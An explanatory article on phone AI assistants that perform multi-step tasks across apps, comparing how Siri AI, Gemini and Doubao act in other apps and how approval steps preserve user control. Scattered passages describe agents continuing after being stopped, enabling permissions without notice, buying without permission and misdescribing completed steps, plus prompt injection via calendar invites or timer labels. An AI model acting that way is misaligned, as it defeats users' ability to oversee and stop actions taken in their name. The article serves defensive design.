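# AI Assistants That Carry Out Tasks Across Phone Apps, and What Happens to User Control

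## What changes when a phone assistant takes a whole task instead of one command

A phone assistant is a program that carries out requests spoken or typed in ordinary language. Apple's Siri and Google's Gemini are the best-known examples. For most of their history, these programs took one command at a time, such as "set a timer" or "play a song". Since late 2025, several companies have released assistants that accept a goal instead, such as improving a photo and sending it to someone, or filling a grocery basket, and work through one app after another to reach it. This saves the user effort, but the user also decides less of what happens. User control here means that people can determine what an assistant does in their name and can stop or reverse actions they don't want.

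### One command, one action

The older design, a single-command assistant, maps one request to one predefined action and then stops. When a user says "Text Mum that I'm running late", speech recognition turns the sound into words. A second component matches the words to an intent, a type of request that developers defined in advance, in this case "send a message". Each intent has a few blanks, called slots, which the assistant fills from the sentence. Here the recipient is Mum and the text is "I'm running late". If a slot stays empty, the assistant asks the user for the missing detail. Then the code for that intent, called a handler, runs once, and the user sees or hears the result.

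An assistant that takes one command at a time makes plenty of mistakes, but their effects are mostly limited. It mishears a name or picks the wrong intent, the user usually notices within seconds, and nothing further happens until the user speaks again. However, this design can't handle requests with two parts. As late as March 2026, MacRumors' *iOS 27 Siri Update Will Let Users Make Multiple Requests at Once* (2026) described a Siri that could handle only a single command for most requests, so getting directions and then sending them to a friend took two commands. In one reader's comment under the article, quite possibly a joke, a user asks for a 30-minute timer and a reminder with five minutes left, and Siri sets a 35-minute timer, roughly the error one would expect from a program with only one slot for two numbers.

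### The loop behind a delegated task

A delegated task is a goal for which the assistant chooses and carries out the steps. Nobody has written a handler for the whole goal, so the assistant runs a loop around a language model. The software gives the model the user's request, the information gathered so far, and a list of operations it can perform. The model picks the next step, and the software carries it out, either through an operation that the app's developer has described to the system or by tapping through the app's screen as a person would. The software then gives the model the result, such as a list of contacts, a changed screen, or an error message, and the model picks another step. The loop ends when the model marks the goal as reached, stops without reaching it, or returns the task to the user. Companies call an assistant that works this way an agent.

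In Siri AI, the rebuilt Siri of 2026, a "system orchestrator" coordinates the models, and an "app toolbox" identifies which app tools might help with a request, according to MacRumors' *Siri AI in iOS 27*. Google's agent lists its planned, current and completed steps in a panel that users can open, according to 9to5Google. The planned steps are provisional because each result can change the next choice, so the assistant has no complete plan to show the user for approval when the request is made.

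Consider the request "brighten this photo and send it to Mum". It is close to what the industry itself advertises. Editing a photo and then sharing it was among the examples Apple gave in 2024, as MacRumors' *Siri in iOS 27* recalls, and in its launch announcement for Siri AI Apple (2026) again offered "editing and sharing a set of photos". The sentence sounds complete. It leaves at least six things open:

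- Which photo. "This" is easy with one picture on the screen and hard in a grid of eleven near-identical shots from the same minute.
- How much editing. Brightness is a slider, not a switch. The tools within reach also go well past it: a second announcement from Apple (2026) describes Photos features that remove distractions from a picture or generate new content beyond its edges. Someone who says "brighten" presumably wants neither, but someone who says "make it look nicer" might get both.
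- Which contact. Mum may have an old number and a new one, or the phone may hold a "Mum" and a "Mum (work)".
- Which messaging app. The family may use one app for photos and another for everything else.
- What caption. It could be nothing, or a line the assistant composes. Siri AI can imitate the way a user normally writes to each recipient, so Mum might not be able to tell.
- When to stop. If the first app fails to send, the assistant may report the failure or try a second app. If it tries the second and the first message then goes through after all, Mum gets the photo twice.

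Single commands also leave things open. "Text Mum" doesn't name an app, but the designers settled that in advance with a rule the user could learn. A model makes the choice again each time, based on whatever it has found. Even two plausible answers to each of the six open decisions would make 64 possible outcomes. Most of them would please Mum, and asking the user about all six decisions would be slower than doing the job by hand. It is hard to tell which of them the user would have cared about.

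### Five changes in control

Giving a phone assistant a whole task instead of a single command changes the user's position in five ways. The assistant makes choices the user never stated, moves data between apps, and takes steps the user doesn't see. Some effects cannot be undone, and the assistant can keep its authority to act after the request is finished.

An unstated choice is one the assistant has to make because the request did not settle it. The photo request has a handful. Google's launch demonstration for app control had far more. As Jacobs describes it in *Google ships the AI assistant Apple promised but hasn't delivered*, Gemini read a family's group chat about dinner, worked out who wanted what, and put together an order on the delivery app Grubhub. The user then reviewed the order, seeing most of its contents for the first time, and confirmed it by hand. The demonstration was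 recorded, so it is little evidence of how often the order comes out right. Apple is also turning a stated choice, the name of the app, into an unstated one, which is convenient for the user. In the developer version of iOS 27.3, a user can leave out the name of an app that is open on the screen or already under discussion, as UA.News' *Apple opens Siri AI to third-party apps* reports.

To complete a task, an assistant may move data from one app to another. It may send a photo from the picture library through a messaging service, possibly with the location where the user took it still attached to the file. Gemini's sources include connected apps, past chats, location and websites where the user is signed in, according to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps*. Links to other apps are off by default, according to Google's *Meet Tasks in Gemini*, so the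 user can decide at the outset whether to allow them. The people the user is messaging don't get that choice. On 20 November 2026, the private messaging app Signal began restricting screenshots by default to keep phone agents away from its chats. ETV Bharat's *ಖಾಸಗಿತನಕ್ಕೆ ಎದುರಾಯ್ತು ಎಐ ಕಂಟಕ* (2026) connects the decision with reports that Meta's Muse agent had captured Signal messages from the screen and displayed the text in its own app. Meta responded that agents need to see the screen to do their work and act only with the user's permission.

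When an assistant takes on a whole task, it can carry out steps the user doesn't see. A single command finishes while the user is still holding the phone. With app control on Android, Gemini runs the app in a separate virtual window in the background, and the user can follow its progress through notifications, step in or stop it. Google's *Let Gemini handle your multi-step daily tasks on Android* (2026) promotes this as "leaving you free to keep using your phone". A footnote to the same announcement reads, "Supervise closely, interrupt when needed." It is hard to supervise closely while using the phone for something else. Google's newer agent, first called Spark and now Tasks, is even further from view. According to Google's description, quoted in GB News' *Gemini Spark is a 'proactive' AI agent to manage your Gmail*, it works in the background even when the user's phone and laptop are off.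 It can run up to 15 tasks at once. The user can open a panel to read the steps of any task, but has to think to do so.

Some of an assistant's side effects cannot be undone. A side effect is a change that an action makes outside the assistant, such as a sent message, a deleted file or a payment. Brightening the photo is harmless as long as the phone keeps the original. But once the photo is sent, Mum may see it before the sender withdraws it, even if the app allows that. Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* says that the company designed the agent to ask before "high-stakes actions like spending money or sending emails". GB News reported this as a promise that Spark will "never" do such things without checking, which is a stronger claim than Google's. Not every change counts as high-stakes. Gemini can add, change and delete entries in Google's to-do list app, Google Tasks, and 9to5Google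 reproduces a warning that it can act on them in bulk without confirmation.

Payments show how quickly an assistant can start handling a step it used to leave to the user. When the agent was still called Spark, it could use a person's signed-in accounts and saved passwords on the web, but Google's *Gemini Spark now integrates with Chrome* said it would hand the task back for payment. This is a takeover, meaning that the user performs the step personally. By November 2026 the agent could complete purchases through Google Pay in the United States. According to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini Tasks diventa gratis*, users can set a spending cap, and Gemini asks for either a confirmation or an authorisation in advance before it pays. A confirmation requires the assistant to show a specific action and wait for a yes or no, whereas an authorisation in advance lets it pay without that pause.

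Some permissions let an assistant keep acting after it finishes the task that prompted them. "Send it to Mum" should authorize one message, but one of the instructions Google suggests for Spark begins "Whenever a new flight or hotel booking confirmation email arrives" and has no end date. Schedules work similarly, with a time or a condition as the trigger. According to unwire.hk's *Google Gemini「任務」免費擴至 190 個國家及地區* (2026), free users can keep ten schedules active, each running at most once a day, while subscribers to the two most expensive plans can keep fifty and choose how often they run. Ten daily schedules run roughly 300 times a month without a new request.

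Phones have offered recurring automations for years, but a user scheduling an agent can know less about what it will do. According to Business Today's *iOS 27 Siri gets smarter*, iOS 27 can build a shortcut, a fixed routine of steps, from a spoken or typed description, and the user can review the routine before saving it. With a scheduled agent, the user approves a goal, and the model may choose different steps from one week to the next.

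Products differ considerably in how far they go on each of these points. Google says its on-phone automations start with the user's command and stop when the task is finished, which limits how long they can act for the user, even though the work happens in the background. When Siri AI takes an event from the screen, it presents a calendar invitation for the user to confirm. Many of MacRumors' sample requests for Siri AI, such as moving a 2pm meeting to Thursday, resemble single commands.

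### From Siri to free background agents

Apple introduced Siri on the iPhone 4S in October 2011, and the one-command pattern lasted, with refinements, for well over a decade. In June 2024 Apple promised a Siri that would act in and across apps, but in early 2025 it announced a delay, which MacRumors attributes to an inadequate underlying architecture. Jacobs pointed out that none of the cross-app features had shipped by the following February.

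In December 2025 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, released a preview of its Doubao assistant on a ZTE phone. The assistant operated other companies' apps for the user until several of the largest blocked it. Google announced its own app control for Android on 25 February 2026, as a beta for the Pixel 10 and Galaxy S26 series in the United States and Korea, covering only selected food, grocery and ride-hailing apps. Spark followed in May, at first for paying subscribers. On 26 August Google connected Spark to Gemini Live, its spoken assistant, so that a spoken request could start a job that runs for days, according to The Next Web's *Gemini Live gains agentic tasks, voice inbox control and personal intelligence* (2026). *Turn your voice into action with new productivity features in Gemini Live* (Joshi, 2026) reported that 63% of Gemini users talk to it out loud.

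Siri AI came out with iOS 27 on 14 September 2026, the date given in Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026). It was a beta, in English only at first, and Apple had said it would not initially offer it on iPhones in the European Union or on any device in China. The released version could also do less than the one Apple is now building. According to Levytam's *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers* (2026), Apple opened a preview on 3 November that lets all developers connect their apps and bundle several actions into one skill, but they cannot submit those apps to the App Store until spring. Siri AI will not get fuller control of Apple's own apps until spring 2027 either, according to AppleInsider's *Siri AI won't get more control of Apple apps until Spring 2027* (2026).

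Google moved faster to offer free access. Infobae's *Google habilitó gratis en 190 países la función de Gemini* (2026) reports that Google made Tasks free in the United States, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and India on 17 November, then announced free access in 190 countries and territories on 2 December. The rollout is gradual, excludes the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria, and is open only to adults with personal accounts. Google said "hundreds of millions" more users would be eligible, but that figure doesn't show how many have switched the feature on.

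OpenAI and Meta are close behind Google with agents called Dots and Muse. La Nación's *Gemini Tasks, el agente de IA de Google, ya está disponible* describes such agents as sending emails, monitoring a user's spending and negotiating car insurance. In late November, *ChatGPT is eyeing Gemini's job on Android, with ability to make calls* (Mehta and AssembleDebug, 2026) reported signs in unreleased features of the ChatGPT app that it may soon place calls, send texts and read the screen on Android phones, though such features sometimes never ship. In a settlement under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, Google agreed to let rival assistants use comparable functions on Android by July 2027.

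## How assistants act inside other apps

Phones deliberately isolate apps by running each one in a sandbox, so a messaging app can't open a photo editor's files or press its buttons. But a task like brightening a photo and sending it to Mum usually takes two apps, so an assistant needs a way to work across them. Companies have built three. With declared actions, an app's developer describes certain operations to the operating system, and the assistant calls them directly. With screen control, the assistant reads the app's screen and produces taps and typing. The assistant can also do the work on a computer in the company's data centre instead of on the phone. What the user can see, limit and stop depends heavily on which method is used, and the user often doesn't choose the method.

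### Declared actions on iPhone and Android

Apple's system for declared actions is App Intents, a set of programming tools that developers use to describe their app's content and the operations on it. Each piece of content, such as a photo or an album in a photo app, is called an entity. According to Apple's *Build intelligent Siri experiences with App Schemas*, the description of an entity covers what it is, how to identify it, and which of its properties matter, such as a title or a date. Each operation is called an intent and consists of a list of inputs and the code that performs the operation.

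Apple supplies schemas, which are fixed templates for common types of content and action. Without them, Siri would have to work out from descriptions alone whether "Dispatch" in one app is the same as "Send" in another. The sendMessage schema, for instance, takes a recipient and a message. A developer picks it from Apple's list and writes the code that connects it to the app's existing send function.

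Apple demonstrates this with UnicornChat, a sample app for chatting with fictional unicorns. When someone says "Send a message to Glow in UnicornChat" and adds the message text, Siri looks for Glow among the app's contacts and passes the matching contact and the text to the send operation. The app sends the message without having to open on the screen, then returns a record of it to the system.

In the same demonstration, the app at first fails to build in Apple's programming software because it lets Siri send messages but not draft them. Siri needs the draft operation for cases in which the user has to confirm a message before it is sent. So a developer can't let Siri send messages without also letting it draft them.

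Siri also has to find the right content, and developers can support this in two ways. They can add the app's content to a system-wide index, which Siri searches by meaning. A request for messages about movies then finds one that names a film without using the word "movie". Or they can leave the content in the app, and Siri passes the user's words to the app to search. The index gives better results, but it makes the user's messages searchable from outside the app that holds them. Apple's engineers say that only the system can read the index.

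Apple uses a separate mechanism, called on-screen awareness, to work out what a user means by "this". Developers attach entities to what the app displays, either by marking one main item, such as an open document, or by labelling every item in a list. When the user says "this photo", Siri can identify the photo from its label instead of guessing from the picture.

In content transfer, the app that holds the item then exports it in a form the receiving app can use. For example, it can export a photo as an image file. Apple's *Discover new capabilities in the App Intents framework* (2026) explains that an app has to export a place as structured data, because Maps needs coordinates or an address to give directions. Developers opt in to these exports, so they can share only a small part of an app's data.

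The fixed list of action types is the obvious weakness of this approach. At a question session Apple held for developers (Apple, 2026), one developer had a time-tracking app that fitted neither the timer type nor the calendar type, and another pointed out that there was no schema for finance. A third asked why Apple doesn't let developers describe their actions in ordinary text for the model to read, as some other AI companies do. That would be more flexible, but the engineers defended the fixed list on grounds of consistency and safety. If the system can identify an action as a money transfer, it can require confirmation. If it can identify a calendar event as shared, it can ask before deleting it, whereas it might delete a private event straight away.

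The safety argument seems right to me-too flexible systems would have less to go on, but it only covers actions on the list.

An action outside Apple's schemas gets neither the built-in confirmation nor the check for shared events. It can still run from the Shortcuts app, from Spotlight search, or when the user speaks a set phrase. For shopping and food apps, Apple offers a general search schema, which opens the app at the results for the user's request and leaves the rest to the user.

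Declared actions have 30 seconds to finish by default. Developers can ask for more time for jobs such as uploading a large photo, and the phone then shows the progress and a stop button. If the user presses it, the app can run any cleanup code its developer wrote, for example to cancel a half-finished upload.

Android's equivalent is AppFunctions. *The Intelligent OS* (McCullough, 2026) describes these as functions that carry their own descriptions and that an assistant can find and run on the phone. It compares them to the Model Context Protocol, a standard that online services use to describe their functions to AI models. In a demonstration with Samsung's Gallery app, a user asks Gemini for pictures of their cat. Gemini picks the matching function and displays the photos that Gallery returns. The user can then have Gemini text them to a friend. The demonstration did not include brightening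 a photo.

### Screen control

Declared actions work only where a developer has written them. Screen control needs no work from the developer, which McCullough presents as its main attraction. The assistant runs the usual loop for a delegated task, but the model works from an image of the app's screen, sometimes with a list of its buttons and text fields. Each step is a tap at a certain point, a swipe or typed text.

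When an assistant calls sendMessage, the system can apply a rule to that named operation. A tap near the bottom of the screen has no such name, and only the screen image shows whether it will place an order or close a menu. Any rule about orders then depends on the model reading the image correctly.

Google keeps Gemini's screen control on Android fairly narrow. The user first gives the Google app permission to read and operate other apps' screens. After a request such as "Book a ride to the airport", Gemini may ask for details or present a plan to confirm. It then opens the ride app in a background window, which Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* calls an "on-device virtual phone environment". The user can tap "View progress" to watch, and completes the final step, such as confirming the ride.

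"On-device" means that the app runs on the phone, though the model that reads the screen may run elsewhere. Chrome Unboxed, a trade blog, says the virtual window keeps the rest of the phone off-limits. Google more cautiously says that Gemini "is designed to restrict its activity" to the apps and actions relevant to the task.

The permission options, "Always allow", "Ask every time" and "Do not allow", apply to screen control as a whole. A user who is willing to let Gemini order pizza but not book cars would have to choose "Ask every time" and refuse each request to book a car.

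The assistant on ByteDance's Doubao phone could control the screen with far fewer limits. According to Sacks (2026), in *China's Agentic AI Controversy*, it was part of the operating system, had blanket access to the screen and to the content of every app, and could tap as if it were the user. Android reserves the permission to send taps and keystrokes into other apps, known as injecting input events, for software signed by the phone's maker, so an ordinary app from a store can't get it. Doubao presumably had this permission or an equivalent, since ByteDance released the phone with its manufacturer, ZTE. One objection from app owners was that banks couldn't tell the assistant's taps from the customer's. Sacks also describes a viral video in which a mirrored view of the phone showed a user's bank balance on other devices signed in to Doubao.

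An assistant without that kind of access can use Android's accessibility service, which exists for people who have difficulty seeing or touching a screen. A screen reader needs the text of every app to read it aloud, and a voice-control tool needs to press buttons. With the same access, an AI assistant can operate nearly any app. Normally the user has to turn the service on in the phone's settings.

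That safeguard can fail when the assistant comes with the phone. Sacks reports on a study of six phones with AI assistants by the Nanfang Compliance Technology Research Institute, a Chinese think tank. The assistants enabled accessibility permissions without notifying users, and could then see chat logs and bank card passwords. Some phones turned the permission off after the task, but others turned it on to hail a ride with the Didi app and left it on. A sample of six phones is too small to show how common this is.

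### A remote machine in the cloud

Gemini Tasks can work without the phone once the user has given it a job. Google's *Put Gemini to work for you* describes it as running in Google's cloud on a virtual machine, which is software that behaves like a complete computer. Each account has its own machine, which Google says it never shares with other users. The machine can run code and open websites in a remote browser.

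Although it runs on a remote machine, it reaches other services by much the same two methods as an assistant on the phone. For Gmail, Calendar and more than 60 other apps, it uses purpose-built connections, which are much like declared actions that run between servers. For everything else, it uses screen control in a browser, opening the website and clicking through it.

In TechRadar's *Google just made its AI agent free*, the writer asked Tasks to return a sweater. Tasks found the purchase in Gmail, read the return policy on the retailer's website, filled in the return form, and asked whether to submit it. To do this, it had to pass order details from a private inbox to the retailer's site, which is harmless when the retailer already has them.

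With the user's permission, Tasks can sign in to websites using saved passwords. In Google's example, a man who received a $389 electricity bill let Gemini into his account on the utility's website. Gemini traced the cost mainly to a heat pump that switched on around 4 p.m., when electricity was most expensive. In Chrome on a computer, the password manager signs in without sharing the password with Gemini, and the user can withdraw this permission for individual sites, according to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*.

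Keeping the password away from the model is useful, but the remote browser also saves cookies, small files that keep the user signed in, for later sessions. While a cookie lasts, it gives much the same access to the account as the password. The user can delete the saved data in the settings, and Google may delete it automatically.

The virtual machine's isolation has a similar limit. It protects other customers, and probably the user's own phone, if something goes wrong inside the machine. It protects the user's inbox much less, because the user has deliberately connected the inbox to the machine.

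Stopping a task can also take more than one try. Google's agent can browse in Chrome on the user's computer or in the remote browser. According to Google's October instructions, pressing "Stop" in Chrome's side panel ends the browsing there, but Gemini then tries to continue another way, possibly in the remote browser. To cancel the task, the user has to press a different "Stop" button in the agent's text box. If a scheduled task runs while the user is offline, they may not be able to stop it.

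Google's Gemini also has two ways to act in other apps on the phone. It uses a connected app when it can, and controls the screen only for apps without such a connection. The two methods have separate settings, so a user who turns off screen control to stop Gemini from acting in other apps still has the connected apps switched on.

### The photo request, step by step

The difference in which data moves is easiest to see by following one request. Suppose the user has a photo open and says, "Brighten this photo and send it to Mum." The following trace combines the parts that Apple describes and assumes that the photo app has declared an action for changing brightness. Apple gives a similar example of applying a cinematic filter to a photo.

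1. Siri receives the sentence and the label that the photo app has attached to the open picture. The label identifies the photo and may include properties such as its date.
2. Siri looks up Mum and gets a name and an identifier. If the user normally writes to her in a particular app, and that app has reported this to the system, Siri can choose the same app.
3. The system calls the editing action with the photo's identity and an amount of brightening, which the model has to choose. The app changes the picture and returns the edited photo as an entity.
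4. The photo app exports the picture as an image file, and the system passes it to the messaging app. Whether the location stays attached depends on how the developer wrote the export.
5. The system calls the send action with the recipient, the image and any caption. The messaging app sends them and returns a record of the sent message.

The photo app doesn't need Mum's name for any of this, and the messaging app receives one picture, not the library. Siri handles both. The trace describes Apple's design, but not every iPhone can do this today, because the App Store doesn't yet accept apps with the new Siri AI connections.

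With screen control, the same request needs an assistant with wide access, such as Doubao, because Google launched Gemini's version only for selected food, grocery and ride apps. The details vary from app to app, but a typical run would look like this:

1. The model receives an image of the photo app. It shows the open photo, perhaps a strip of neighbouring pictures, and any notification that has just arrived. The model returns a tap on "Edit".
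2. The next image shows the editing tools. The model returns a drag along the brightness slider, and then needs another image to check the result.
3. An image of the save menu follows. If the app offers both "Save" and "Save as copy", this tap may decide whether the original survives.
4. The share menu comes next, often with the names and faces of people the user writes to most. The model returns a tap on the messaging app.
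5. The messaging app opens on a list of chats, with the first words of other people's messages. The model types "Mum" and picks one of the results.
6. An image of the chat shows whatever Mum and the user last wrote to each other. The model adds a caption or leaves it out, and taps "Send".
7. A last image shows whether the message went.

That makes about eight images of the screen. Most of what they contain is unrelated to the request, and some of it belongs to other people. With declared actions, the apps exchange one image and a few labelled details.

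Gemini Tasks could attempt a version of the request in the cloud. Google lists Google Photos and image-editing models among the services Gemini Tasks can use, and it can send email through Gmail. The photo would have to be in the user's online library. An image model produces a new picture instead of moving a slider, so it may change more than the brightness.

### The routes compared

In the table, the screen-control column describes Gemini on Android unless it names another product, and the remote-machine column describes Gemini Tasks.

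| | Declared actions | Screen control | Remote machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user can see | Often only the result, since the app may never open. Long actions on iPhone show their progress. | A live view of the app, if the user opens it. | A panel with steps and files, and a view of the remote browser. |
| How finely permission can be set | Developers choose which actions and data to offer. Siri can require confirmation for certain types of action. | One setting with three options for screen control as a whole. Accessibility access can expose every app's screen. | App by app for connections. Users can set some routine actions to "Always allow". Chrome on a computer has site-by-site control of saved passwords. |
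| How to stop a task | Long actions on iPhone have a stop button. Short ones may finish before the user reacts. | "Stop task" in the chat or notification, or "Take control". | "Stop" in the text box. Stopping only the browsing may send the agent down another route. |
| What can be undone | Whatever the app can reverse. A cancelled action can clean up if the developer wrote code for it. | Whatever the user can reverse in the app. An abandoned order may leave items in the cart. | The user reverses changes in Google's office apps by hand, through a link in the confirmation. Turning the agent off leaves its changes in place. |
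| What breaks when an app changes | A new screen design should break nothing. A removed or altered action fails. | A moved button or a new pop-up can mislead the model, and an app can block screen capture, as Signal has. | Connections fail as declared actions do, and websites as screens do. Some sites resist automated visitors, so the user has to click the final button. |

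## The view that the user should approve each consequential step

However an assistant accesses an app, it needs a rule for when to stop and ask the user. Apple and Google use versions of the same rule, in which the assistant does routine work alone and the user decides on any action that would have serious side effects.

The case for this rule is that a few steps carry most of a task's risk. Filling a grocery basket can take forty taps, but a wrong one does little harm because the user can remove the item, whereas the single tap that pays may be hard to reverse. Pausing before payment takes the user a few seconds and gives them a chance to catch mistakes from all the earlier steps. They judge a specific action with its details filled in, so they don't have to predict what the assistant might do. They may also know something that isn't on the phone, such as that their mother has just changed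 her number. Apple also tells developers that unintended side effects are a known risk with large language models, and that asking people whether an action looks right protects them.

Approval steps existed before delegated tasks. Apple's earlier design guidance for Siri described a "confirm phase" between collecting the details of a command and carrying it out, and required it for tasks with financial impact. Someone who gave a single command had usually just stated the action aloud, but with a delegated task, the confirmation may be the first time the user sees what the assistant has chosen.

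### Apple's risk check

Apple's *Secure your app* (2026), a talk for developers, explains how Siri AI decides when to ask. The process runs in this order:

1. A developer adopts one of Apple's schemas for an action, and the action inherits the schema's risk metadata, a label that reflects its side effects. Apple counts deleting things, sending data out and changing shared content among the riskier effects.
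2. The user makes a request. The model picks an action and fills in its details.
3. Before the action runs, a separate component called Risk Evaluation combines the label with the current state of the system.
4. If the combined risk is high, Siri asks the user to confirm.
5. If the user accepts, the action runs. If the user declines, the system never calls the app's code.

The model chooses the action but cannot skip the check. If instructions hidden in a calendar invitation tricked the model into choosing "delete photo", the request would still have to pass Risk Evaluation. Apple's engineers advise developers to start with safeguards that work the same way every time, because their guarantees are easier to audit than those of a model that might ignore a warning.

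A normally harmless action can become harmful depending on the state of the system. Apple gives the example of a kitchen timer. Setting one seems safe, but the model can write a text label for it, and an attacker could get the model to store instructions there. When the user later asks Siri to list the timers, the model would read those instructions. Apple therefore doesn't exempt timers from confirmation altogether, but makes the requirement depend on the circumstances.

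This flexibility makes Siri harder to predict, so a user can't safely assume that it will always ask before it sends something. Apple's talk doesn't set out everything that counts as system state, or how high the risk has to be. In *Structuring Multi-Step Confirmations and Disambiguation in Siri Voice UX*, an Apple engineer says only that Siri "may automatically confirm" actions with side effects, such as deletions. When Siri messages Glow the unicorn in Apple's demonstration, the presenter mentions no pause. That could be reasonable, since the user had just dictated the recipient, the app and the text.

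The check also depends on the information developers provide. Siri treats content as private by default and may then skip the confirmation. Apple's *OwnershipProvidingEntity* shows how a photo app can report that an album is public or shared with family, so that Siri asks before changing it and mentions the sharing in the prompt. If the developer leaves this out, Siri may change a shared family album without asking.

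Developers can add their own confirmations, which matters most for actions that fit none of Apple's schemas. Apple tells them to call *requestConfirmation()* before any work that might be destructive or unsafe. If the user cancels, the request produces an error and the action does not continue.

Apple's *Messages* sets a stricter rule for messaging apps, which must support five actions together: drafting, sending, editing a sent message, unsending it and changing whether it counts as read. The draft action opens the app so that the user can start or continue a message by touch. This lets the user change a message as well as approve or refuse it. Someone who likes the photo but not the caption can fix the caption and press send themselves. Without a draft action, they would have to refuse and describe the whole message again.

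Lock-screen authentication guards against someone other than the phone's owner using Siri. Siri works on a locked phone, so a thief could ask it to read out private data or delete photos. To prevent this, each schema has a default rule on whether the user must unlock the phone first. Developers can make the rule stricter, but an app with a weaker rule fails to build. For actions without a schema, developers set the rule themselves. Unlocking the phone shows who is asking, but it doesn't show that they want this particular photo deleted, so a risky action may also need the user's confirmation.

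Refusal also has a limited effect, because it blocks the next action but does not undo earlier ones. A user who refuses to send the photo still has a brightened copy. According to Apple's *App Intents updates*, developers have been able to make their actions reversible through Siri's action system since June 2026, but they have to write the reversal themselves. In *Confirmation, permissions, and reversibility for agentic actions*, one developer asked Apple what happens when a task with several steps fails partway, and whether apps can show users a record of what Siri did. An engineer referred the developer to a different forum instead of answering.

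### Google's rules for Android screen control

Google divides consequential steps into two groups, according to who performs them. As of June 2026, Google lists four kinds of step for which Gemini may pause and ask for a takeover:

- entering sensitive information, such as a password or payment details
- finalising a transaction
- signing in to an app
- creating an account

For other steps, Gemini aims to ask for confirmation and then performs the step itself. Google's examples are sending a message to a driver and changing a delivery address. Asking about the address is sensible even though changing it is free, because a user who later checks only the items and the total could have the order sent to the wrong house.

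A takeover is the stronger protection because it doesn't rely on the assistant pressing the right button. It also keeps card numbers out of the conversation with Gemini. Google tells users never to type such details into the chat, but to take control and enter them in the app.

Between pauses, the user can watch Gemini's background window live, take control of the app there, or end the task. Ending it takes one tap in the notification or two in the chat. These controls work well for someone who is already watching but are less useful to someone who has put the phone away, because Gemini can press a wrong button faster than a person can open a notification.

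Google says only that Gemini "may" pause and "aims" to ask. Both depend on Gemini reading the screen correctly, because the effect of a tap depends on what is on the screen. Google warns that Gemini might complete a purchase without permission, or ask the user to take over a step it could normally do.

Google calls monitoring "the most important way to protect against risk", ranking it above its own confirmations. This is in tension with the appeal of approving each consequential step, which is that the user only has to pay attention at a few decisions. If the user has to watch the whole task, the pauses for approval serve as a backup.

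### Sorting phone actions by their consequences

Any rule about consequential steps needs a way to identify them. *From Interaction to Impact* (Zhang, Schoop and colleagues, 2024) is one of the first detailed attempts to do this for phones. The team, most of whom worked at Apple, drafted a classification and revised it in four workshops with 12 experts on language models, phone interfaces and AI safety. The final version has 10 general categories and 35 specific ones, covering effects on the user, effects on other people, and whether the user can check that an action worked.

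The experts found reversibility much harder to define than the researchers had expected. The first draft had three levels: instantly reversible, reversible in several steps, and irreversible without outside help. After the workshops, the draft also covered time limits, since some apps let users withdraw a message only within, say, two minutes. It also covered stages, since an order is easy to cancel before it ships but has to be returned afterwards, and effects that remain after a reversal, such as a notification the other person has already received.

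The team then collected examples. Fifteen participants used a virtual iPhone to record actions they would not want an AI to perform alone, choosing from 97 common apps. Trained annotators rated each action on a scale that matches the approval view closely:

| Rating | What the annotator wanted | Share of the 209 rated recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal impact | The assistant can do it without asking | 26.8% |
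| Moderate impact | Confirm it, or see a summary first | 49.3% |
| Significant impact | Do it personally | 23.9% |

These shares don't describe ordinary phone use, because the researchers had asked for worrying examples. In two existing collections of phone tasks, which consist mostly of browsing and searching, annotators rated only 7.8% (AndroidControl) and 1.86% (MoTIF) of the tasks moderate or significant.

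Two annotators gave an action the same overall rating 95% of the time, but agreed on its reversibility only 55.5% of the time. Part of the gap arises because reversibility had five options and the overall rating had three. Still, people seem to know whether they want an assistant to ask them, even when they disagree about how easy an action is to undo.

Simple rules about when to require approval can be hard to apply. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends approval for every irreversible action, and more scrutiny when an action affects other people, costs a lot or is new to the agent. It also tells the agent to ask when it isn't confident about what the user meant. It reasonably counts sending an email as irreversible and reading a file as reversible, but a message that can be recalled for two minutes would be much harder to classify.

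Zhang and colleagues also tested whether five language models could make these judgements. Giving a model the classification improved its predictions of the overall rating, but the models missed the subtler effects and tended to overestimate impact, which would make an assistant ask for approval too often. The models date from 2024, so newer ones may well do better.

Zhang and colleagues treated everything up to the final press of a button as one action, but later work looks at single taps. *CORA* (2026) pairs a phone environment in which taps can have irreversible results with a set of tests called Phone-Harm, and labels the risk of each step. *SeerGuard* (2026) has a model predict what a proposed tap will do, then judge the result against categories such as financial transactions and irreversible changes. Such systems try to label what a tap does, which a schema already does for a declared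 action. *OS-Sentinel* (2025) counts missing approval as a danger in itself. Its "over-automation" risk category covers sensitive or high-stakes tasks that an assistant carries out without the user's awareness or approval.

*MobileGrail* (2026) comes closest to the approval view. It is a safety check that runs on the phone and tests whether the next tap would itself cause an unauthorised consequence, such as spending money, losing data or disclosing something. If a confirmation screen will appear before the consequence, the tap can usually go ahead. If the tap may cause harm and no confirmation follows, the check marks it unsafe. In *MobileGrail*, the user's approval can't authorise harm to other people.

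### Where the pause falls in the photo request

In the request "Brighten this photo and send it to Mum", only sending clearly needs approval. If brightening would overwrite the original, the assistant can save a copy instead of asking.

The best time for the assistant to ask for approval is just before it sends the photo, when it has finished editing and has chosen a recipient and an app. If it asked earlier, for instance by showing a plan to brighten and send the photo, the user would have no finished picture to judge. Once the photo is sent, the user can only try to withdraw the message.

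The confirmation then has to show what will actually leave the phone:

- The recipient, with the number or account as well as the name. "Mum" doesn't tell the user whether the photo is going to her old number.
- The edited image itself, large enough to judge, preferably beside the original. The prompt should also mention the location if it is still attached.
- The app that will send it.
- The caption in full, if there is one.

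Apple's system can supply much of this. Developers can give each piece of content a title, a subtitle and an image, which Siri can use in its confirmations. The amount of detail depends on what the developer provides. For example, a contact with only a title would appear as "Mum".

The model's own description of a step would be a poor basis for approving it. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people use AI agents for jobs such as booking travel and editing images. The most frequent error was a mismatch between the steps the agent listed and what it had done. In one case, the list gave July 4th as the start date of a trip, while the screenshot showed July 9th. A prompt that only reads "Send the brightened photo to Mum?" could be wrong in the same way if the assistant had not actually brightened the photo.

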